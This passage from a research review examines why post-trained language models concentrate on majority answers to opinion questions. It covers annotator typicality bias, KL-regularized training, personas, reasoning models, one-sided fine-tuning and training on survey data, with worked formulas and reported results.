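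### Annotators prefer familiar text

The formulas so far take the annotators' preferences as given. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a reason those preferences might favour conventional answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to trust text that is easy to process. If annotators do the same, they will prefer typical responses to unusual ones of equal quality, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.

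They measure how typical a response is by its probability under a base model, and they write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y),

leaving out a noise term that cancels. Here r_true is the response's real quality and α is the weight that annotators give to familiarity (a different α from the one in Soft Preference Learning). Putting this reward into the KL-regularized objective gives an optimal model proportional to

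π₀(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several responses are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so training only raises their starting probabilities to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the lead of the response that was most likely before training.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more probable response more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. A response that was somewhat more probable than the other in its pair (one standard deviation above the average difference) was 17 to 19 percentage points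 more likely to be rated more helpful than one that was somewhat less probable (one standard deviation below). When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were between 0.46 and 0.49.

In a second check, five smaller base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs across four preference datasets, where chance would be 50%. The effect is consistent but small. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so that result is not evidence about human psychology.

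The estimates are good evidence that raters tend to choose more typical responses, but weaker evidence that they do so because those responses are familiar. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, organisation and tone, and a base model may give a higher probability to the better-written one. Raters who only wanted good writing would then appear to prefer typical writing.

The estimate of α also doesn't match the formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole response, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimated α from the average log-probability per token. Using α = 0.57 directly, with β = 0.1, gives a γ of 6.7, and a response that started out 1.5 times as likely as an equally good rival would end up 15 times as likely. But for a response of 200 tokens, the total is 200 times the average, so the weight on the total should be 0.57/200, or about 0.003. That makes γ about 1.03,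 and the same response would end up only 1.52 times as likely. Typicality bias could be much stronger for short answers, but the study didn't estimate it for them separately. This evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim that typicality bias plays a central role in the loss of diversity.

On opinion questions, annotators' preference for typical text favours whatever the starting model was already inclined to write, so the model gives its top answer more often but the top answer stays the same. Annotators who hold the opposite view can reverse the top answer. In the matched pairs of base and post-trained models, confidence usually changed more than the favoured answer did. That looks more like the effect of typicality, but other causes, including SFT, could produce the same pattern.

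The two explanations also overlap. If annotators choose a response partly because it is familiar, that preference already raises p. Adding a separate typicality term to a formula that uses the observed p would count the effect of familiarity twice.

### Weak penalties and single-peaked targets

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training objective itself often leads to mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one answer when several are good. The paper shows that, with common settings, even perfect training with unlimited computing power would produce a distribution with a single peak. This differs from the common view that models lose diversity because of a fault in training, such as too little exploration of alternative answers.

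Their argument starts from the ratio between any two responses at the optimum:

log(π(y)/π(z)) = log(π₀(y)/π₀(z)) + (r(y) − r(z))/β.

When rewards differ and β is small, the last term dominates. If two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes the one with the higher reward about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. This case matters most for opinions because a reward model will rarely give two stances exactly the same score.

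When two answers earn equal rewards, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, whatever the value of β. Training therefore leaves a rare answer less likely than an equally good common one. This is usual in mathematics, where every correct solution earns the same reward.

Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by reversing the KL divergence, so that the penalty depends on the starting model's responses instead of the trained model's. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the shape of the optimum but doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose annotators split 60–40 between two answers that the starting model gives equally often. With β = 0.1, their formula would give a split of 89–11 with the reversed penalty and 98–2 with the standard one.

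Their simplest experiment with a language model asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick "1" or "2" at random and rewarded both answers equally. After ordinary training, the model gave only one of the two numbers in all but one of the runs. That number was usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The theory of the optimum doesn't fully explain the collapse. With equal rewards, the model should have kept its starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, but some ended on 2, which the formula rules out when 1 started ahead. Chance may have pushed each run towards one answer early in training, and later training may have reinforced it. A model could settle on an opinion in the same way, even without a majority behind it.

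GX-Chen and colleagues found much less collapse in a more realistic experiment. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a separate reward model, then counted how many functionally different responses it gave to each test prompt. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.88 or 3.96 after it, depending on the algorithm, a difference well within the margin of error. A measure of diversity in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while the variety of word sequences increased. The starting model had already been through post-training, so it may have had less diversity left to lose.

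Their remedy adjusts the rewards so that every response above a quality threshold becomes equally likely. This suits tasks such as drug discovery, where they also tested it, because the aim there is to find as many good molecules as possible. On the car question, it would replace a 98–2 split with 50–50, which overstates the minority's share by 10 points.

### The theory on opinion questions

In all of these formulas, "majority" means most annotators, not most of the public. If 60% of residents support the car ban but only 40% of annotators do, a model with even starting odds and β = 0.1 would answer yes less than 2% of the time after training. When most annotators disagree with the public, the mechanism that otherwise produces population-consensus bias makes the model confidently give the public's minority answer.

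The annotator is sometimes a language model. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback, so p in that dataset describes GPT-4's preferences. Training on it would amplify whatever lean GPT-4 has. If a model judges more consistently than a group of people, p would also be more extreme before the power 1/β is applied.

The data may also contain few comparisons between opposing views. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets usually take similar stances. The reward model still scores each stance, but that score comes from its pretraining or from other features of the text, such as politeness, that happen to correlate with one side.

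Reward models score some opinions above others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, paired each question in OpinionQA and PRISM with each possible answer, scored the pairs with seven open reward models, and converted the scores into opinion distributions. This method avoids refusals, and the order of the options can't affect the result because the model scores each answer separately. On PRISM, alignment with all respondents varied widely between reward models, from 0.732 to 0.930.

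The seven models were more alike in which groups they matched best. Their rankings of the demographic groups on OpinionQA had an average correlation of 0.67, with higher correlations for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83). The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They matched people with incomes below $30,000 better than most groups, and people with strong ideological views worse.

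Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced a similar pattern to evenly spread answers. A reward model whose scores barely differ between answers will yield a nearly even distribution and could get a high alignment score without favouring anyone's opinions. Elle's results show that reward models differ in how they score opinions, but are weak evidence about whose opinions the models reward.

The conversion from scores to shares also matters. Elle's distributions correspond to training with β = 1 and even starting odds. If a reward model's scores imply 55% for yes, its distribution resembles that of a divided public, but a language model trained on those scores with β = 0.1 and the same starting odds would answer yes 88% of the time. Under the KL-regularized objective, the size of the gap between scores determines how concentrated the answers become and, when the starting odds are uneven, which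 answer is most likely. Reward models that rank answers the same way can therefore produce different trained models, contrary to what Elle argues.

Elle didn't report how often the highest-scoring answer was the public's most common one. Calculating this from the existing scores would be the simplest available check on whether reward models favour majority answers.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) points out that these mechanisms come from the training objective and the annotators, so collecting more comparisons would not remove them. Preference training also cannot be the only cause of concentrated answers, since Mistral 7B's answers became far more concentrated after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone.

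The formulas make predictions precise enough to test on opinion questions. For a question with two answers, the log of the model's odds should shift by log(p/(1 − p))/β. Halving β should therefore double the shift, and the model's answers should hardly change on questions where the annotators' comparisons split evenly. So far researchers have checked only part of one prediction, that a stronger incentive for entropy makes a model's stances more varied. No study has measured annotators' opinions on contested questions, trained a model on their comparisons and checked whether its answers changed by the predicted amount.

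Such a study could also distinguish between the explanations by asking the annotators for their own opinions as well as their comparisons. If they choose responses they agree with, the comparisons should match their opinions, and the model should move towards the annotators' majority answer even where it initially favoured a different one. If they mainly choose familiar text, the comparisons should match the starting model's probabilities, and the model should become more certain of answers it already favoured. Questions with three ordered answers would test the Borda result if the middle answer had the fewest first choices and the most second choices.

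## Whether personas, reasoning or retraining remove the bias

Researchers have tried to make models' answers as varied as people's by changing the prompt and by training the models further. If a prompt restores the variety, the model could still produce it. The results of further training are harder to interpret, because training can teach a model to vary its answers regardless of what made them uniform.

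### Personas

Giving a model many different characters to play should make its pooled answers more varied. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) tested this with 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. Özkan turned each respondent's background and answers into a short character description. In each run, 40 characters each chose one option in a scenario, and Özkan pooled their choices. The same model also directly estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option.

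Across 20 runs, the most common option received an average of 68.5% of the characters' choices, but only 35.8% in the verbalized distributions. In a larger set of scenarios, the characters converged most when one option was clearly the sensible choice. But they also converged in most runs about taste or identity, and on a question about food, 96% of their choices were the same.

Both figures come from the model, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far the model's answers are from real people's. Part of the gap probably arises because the verbalized distributions were too flat. In a comparison with real survey answers, verbalized distributions from three model families had standard deviations 26% to 37% too large, while simulated respondents' answers had only about half the real spread.

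For a more direct comparison with people, Özkan had the characters vote in a past national election, leaving party preference out of their descriptions. The largest party won 42.6% of the real vote but 88% of the characters' votes. The model got the most common answer right but overstated its share by 45 points.

A model could make this error even if it knew the party's true support. Supporters of quite different parties had given similar survey answers, so it was hard to infer a character's party from their values. If the largest party is the best guess for almost every character, a model that always picks the best guess will give that party almost every vote. Drawing each vote at random from accurate probabilities would avoid this. In the survey task, however, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3 did not change the spread, so the model was probably close to certain about each character's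 answer.

The personas had some effect. When characters booked a flight, 32% of the 31 high-income characters paid extra for comfort, compared with 7% of the 27 middle-income ones. But 80% of all the characters took the cheapest option. Adding an invented backstory made survey answers even less varied, reducing their standard deviation to between 20% and 37% of that of real people's answers.

Özkan's remedy is to have the model first write out its estimate of the whole distribution of answers, then assign answers to characters so that the totals match. This works around the problem without changing how the model answers in character, and the result can only be as accurate as the estimate.

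### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning could make a model's answers more varied if the model considers people who disagree, or less varied if it settles on a single best answer. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a 2010 survey in which 52 Koreans in their twenties chose between brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. The data had never been public, so the models were probably not trained on them. Ten models answered as each respondent, either immediately or after writing background assumptions about that person.

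Without reasoning, the models' answers had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.264 from people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The divergence rose to 0.286 when the models reasoned freely and 0.290 when they followed a set structure. Moon and colleagues suggest that reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows its answers, but they didn't measure the narrowing separately. A shift toward different answers could also increase the divergence. The models also became worse at predicting which promotions would appeal to people, with the correlation falling from 0.759 to 0.692, so narrowing may not be the whole explanation.

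The instructions also told the models not to reach any conclusion about brand or quantity, so the models wrote something closer to a backstory than to an argument for a choice. This makes the result similar to Özkan's. The persona's format mattered more than the reasoning did. Presenting the same personal details as structured data instead of a written description reduced the divergence from 0.283 to 0.237.

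Models trained on checkable tasks reason differently because their training rewards correct answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models predict disagreement among annotators. The annotators had judged whether posts contained hate speech or certain emotions, and which of two chatbot responses was more helpful. The paper compared DeepSeek's reasoning models with RLHF models built on the same base models. Only the largest reasoning model was itself trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, since DeepSeek made the smaller ones by fine-tuning on the largest one's output.

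The table shows how far the models' estimates were from the real share of annotators, in percentage points, on the items that divided annotators most. Each figure is an average over five datasets and five model sizes.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, immediate answer | 26 | 24 |
| RLHF, reasoning first | 21 | 24 |
| Reasoning model | 25 | 26 |

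Ni and colleagues conclude that training on checkable tasks significantly harms predictions when people disagree, but the averages support a narrower conclusion. Without examples, the reasoning models did slightly better than RLHF models that answered immediately, though worse than RLHF models that reasoned first. None of the methods did well. The minority label on these items received between a third and half of the votes, so a program that always guessed 50% would have been off by at most 17 points.

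The reasoning models were better suited to finding the majority's label. When the prompt asked for the most likely label and the researchers sampled ten answers, the reasoning models beat the RLHF models in 62.5% of comparisons. They lost that advantage when asked to write percentages. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which two DeepSeek models made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model treated all annotators as if they would apply the guidelines the same way, while the RLHF model took their different backgrounds into account.

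This suggests how training on mathematics and code could change a model's answers to opinion questions, even though the training includes no such questions. A model that has learned to search for the correct answer may treat a contested question as if it had one. But the models in this study were predicting other people's labels, so their errors don't show that their own opinions had become more concentrated.

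### Training a model to take one side

If a persona fails to change a model's answer, post-training may have damaged the model's ability to take another view, or the model may never have had that ability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested for such damage by training models towards one side of a disagreement. At intervals during training, they checked whether the models could still take the other side.

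The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two reasonable options each. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, for 12 runs per model. They kept about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

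The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows Llama's results on the test questions. Its last column shows the effect of a later repair, which trained the model to identify which answer matched a described view.

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side when the prompt names no side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
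| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identifies which answer matches either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first row starts at 50% because half the runs trained the model towards each side. Dierking and colleagues call the rise from there "default collapse". It was just as strong on work and family, which the training questions did not cover, so the models had learned a general preference and not just particular answers.

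The first row counts how often the trained side's answer was the more likely one, so a model that gave that answer 51% on every question would score 100%. Default collapse is therefore a shift toward one side across questions, and it doesn't by itself show that the model puts too much probability on one answer to any single question. The models' written answers show that the shift was large. Their average rose from 4.00 to 6.09 on a seven-point scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is entirely on the trained side, even though the training included only multiple-choice questions.

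The second row measures steerability, the share of questions on which the model follows instructions for both sides. After training, the model almost always chose the trained side's answer, whatever the instructions. Training had also moved probability away from the letters A and B, which the test relies on. But even in the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, steerability was no higher than 0.9%.

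The models lost much less of their ability to take the untrained side when they wrote freely than when they answered multiple-choice questions. Their average score for following an instruction to take that side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, where 7 means fully following it. On average they still argued for the requested side, so the multiple-choice results overstate the loss.

### Can't or won't

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but still gives its usual answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures, and they used the recognition test in the table's third row to distinguish them. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed, which suggests "can't" failures.

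A simpler explanation for the recognition failures is that the model has learned to choose the trained side's option every time. To pass, a model must choose one option when the prompt describes one view and the other option when it describes the opposite view, so a model that always chooses the same side will fail even if it understands both. The written answers fit this explanation, because a model that can argue for a view on request must have some grasp of it.

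The damage was easy to repair. A few updates raised recognition to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the trained side remained the default on 90% of questions. The training included no instructions to take a side. However, the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so the model may just have relearned to pay attention to the description in the prompt.

Persona experiments test whether a model can give answers other than the majority's, not how often it does so by default. A model that answers faithfully as a retiree or a student may still give the majority's answer whenever the prompt specifies no persona.

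### One-sided preference training

The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization (DPO) and Llama 3.1 with RLHF. They varied β, the strength of the penalty in the preference-training formula (their paper uses β for the inverse). Under DPO, the models moved almost entirely to the trained side at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05.

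Under RLHF, the default also depended on the penalty. The model gave the trained side's answer the higher probability on 52% of test questions at β = 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. Steerability on multiple-choice questions also fell faster under a weaker penalty. This pattern didn't hold for written answers, where steerability fell during training but was lowest at some of the stronger penalties.

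One experiment bears on how a majority among annotators becomes a model's default. The researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of training questions to simulate disagreement among annotators. At β = 0.001, the RLHF models favoured the majority's side on 93% of test questions after a 75–25 split, about the same as the 92% after unanimous labels. After a 55–45 split, the figure was 70%.

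The reward models help explain this. In most runs, those trained on a 75–25 split gave the majority's side the higher score on nearly every question. The median score difference was between 0.03 and 0.26, much less than the 1.1 that a perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model would give. But at β = 0.001, even a difference of 0.03 is enough in theory to make the preferred answer nearly certain.

### How far this resembles ordinary post-training

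This kind of training is only a simplified model of what developers do. It rewarded only one side of one value for three passes through the data, while ordinary post-training mixes many tasks and aims. Bhatia and colleagues also found that the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets usually take similar stances. In these experiments, the researchers chose which side to reward, and rewarded each side in half the runs. Their results show that a consistent lean in the training signal can spread to new topics and make other views harder to elicit, but they can't show that ordinary post-training favours majority answers.

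The effect was also weaker on real opinion questions. Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with 719 political questions from Pew, on which more than 65% of very liberal Democrats gave one answer and more than 65% of very conservative Republicans gave the opposing one. Before training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of the test questions and followed instructions to answer as either group on only 46%, so much of its difficulty in taking other views predated the experiment.

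One-sided training reduced steerability on these questions from 46% to 31%. Recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the loss of steerability can't have come from a loss of recognition, as the CDEval results had suggested. The repair raised both to about 65%. A little training could therefore correct some of the model's failures to represent political groups, although its default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions.

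### Setting a target for each view

A developer can also try to prevent default collapse during preference training. Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which adds a penalty for departing from a chosen mix of views. The developer maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀) − λ × KL(s‖t),

where s is the share of the model's responses that take each stance, t is the target share and λ is the strength of the new penalty. For a single question with two stances, the best possible model has

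final odds = (odds after ordinary training)^(1 − w) × (target odds)^w, where w = λ/(λ + β).

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the car ban and ordinary preference training with β = 0.1 produces a model that supports it 98% of the time. With a 60–40 target, the new penalty would reduce this to 90% at λ = 0.1 and 68% at λ = 1. In theory, the penalty changes only how often each stance appears. Among responses with the same stance, those that ordinary training would have favoured remain more likely.

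The version that the researchers tested instead pooled the responses to all questions on the same dimension, because estimating the mix of stances for each question would take many responses per question. A model could therefore meet a pooled 60–40 target by always taking one side on 60% of the questions and always taking the other side on the rest.

Dierking and colleagues call pooling arguably the more natural goal, because having views appear in the right proportions across questions matters more than having a model vary its answer to the same request. That is reasonable for a single user. But if a million people ask a chatbot about the car ban, a pooled target would not stop it from giving them all the same answer.

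They tried the method in two preliminary runs. Each run rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target distribution for another, and a judge model rated the stance of each response. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. On the rewarded dimensions, the trained models still gave the rewarded side a probability of 97% and 91%. The researchers made up the targets instead of taking them from a survey, and they didn't test whether the models remained steerable.

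### Training on survey answers

Survey data can be used to train models to match the answers of a real population. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 US groups, such as Democrats, Southerners and people with low incomes. Each prompt named a group and asked a question. Training moved the model's probability for each answer token towards the share of that group who chose that answer.

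They tested the models on OpinionQA and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, using the best prompt for each base model before training.

| Model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
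| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| *Uniform guess* | *0.178* | | *0.208* | |

Before training, the smaller models were barely better than a uniform guess. Training removed between 32% and 42% of the distance between the models' answers and the respondents' answers. The improvement was about as large for age groups, which weren't in the training data, so the models had learned more than the opinions of the 22 groups they were trained on. The remaining distance was still far above the 0.03 or so between different samples of the same respondents.

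Because their main measure is a distance, it doesn't show how much of the improvement was in direction and how much in concentration.

Suh and colleagues compared ordinary prompting with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system that combines models trained on text from different communities and uses a chat model to produce the final answer. Modular Pluralism picked a group's most common answer 44% of the time, versus 27% for ordinary prompting. But it was worse at reproducing the spread of opinion, and its Wasserstein distance of 0.285 was much worse than that of a uniform guess. The researchers attribute this partly to chat models' tendency to put high probability on one answer.

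### How much data it takes

Post-trained models can also learn to vary their answers as much as people do. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen assistants on individual people's answers to the GSS, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They measured concentration as the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, which is Σ pᵢ² if a share pᵢ of the population gives answer i. On the car question, a model that always answers yes gives matching answers 1.9 times as often as residents do.

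Before training, three of the four assistants gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people in a typical demographic group. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level. After training on about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. The improvement held in a check with respondents left out of the training data.

Fine-tuning on small amounts of data could make the problem worse. Early in training, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the GSS rose to 2.2 before falling back towards 1. Even when the examples come from the right population, a small set can differ from it by chance and push a model too far towards some answers. Fine-tuning can therefore create over-concentration in a model that had almost none.

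Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the error in the matching probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model. For a model that answers yes to the car question 70% of the time, the divergence is 0.023, so the error can be at most 0.15, and it is actually 0.06. A model that has learned to match the population's answers closely enough therefore can't remain badly over-concentrated.

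The reverse isn't true, because the matching probability doesn't depend on which answer is more common. A model that answers yes 40% of the time and no 60% has the same matching probability as the residents, but it gives the minority's answer more often.

### What a correction reveals about the cause

These results show that language models don't have to produce over-concentrated answers, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't always cause them. They don't show where the concentration came from. Training on survey data moves the model toward the right distribution, so it could correct the concentration equally well whether the cause was pretraining, SFT or preference training.

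Comparing the effects of retraining on models with different starting points is more informative. Suh and colleagues gave the same survey training to Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Before this training, the chat model put most of its probability on a particular answer letter, such as A. Training made its answers more varied, but it still did significantly worse on the GSS than the retrained base model, so some effect of its earlier post-training remained. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and it can't separate the effects of SFT and preference training because the chat version had been through both.

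Suh and colleagues also trained a model on only the most common answer to each question, and this version matched people worst. The loss function was the same in both cases and, as in pretraining, rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data. The difference therefore came from the training examples, which makes them a possible cause of the bias.

A dataset with one answer per example can still reflect how people are split if the answers come from different people, as they did in the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues. Instruction data may be more like the top-answer version, especially when one model writes all the responses and usually takes the same position. SFT could then cause over-concentration without any preference training, as appears to have happened with Mistral 7B. Nobody has measured how often responses in real instruction datasets give the majority's answer to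 contested questions.

The corrections may also not extend to ordinary questions from users. Both survey studies specified which group the model should represent and tested it on survey questions with listed options. Neither tested whether the retrained model would give more varied answers to a user who asked for its view on the car ban. The CDEval experiment gives reason for caution, because its repair made the models almost fully steerable but left their default answer unchanged on most questions.
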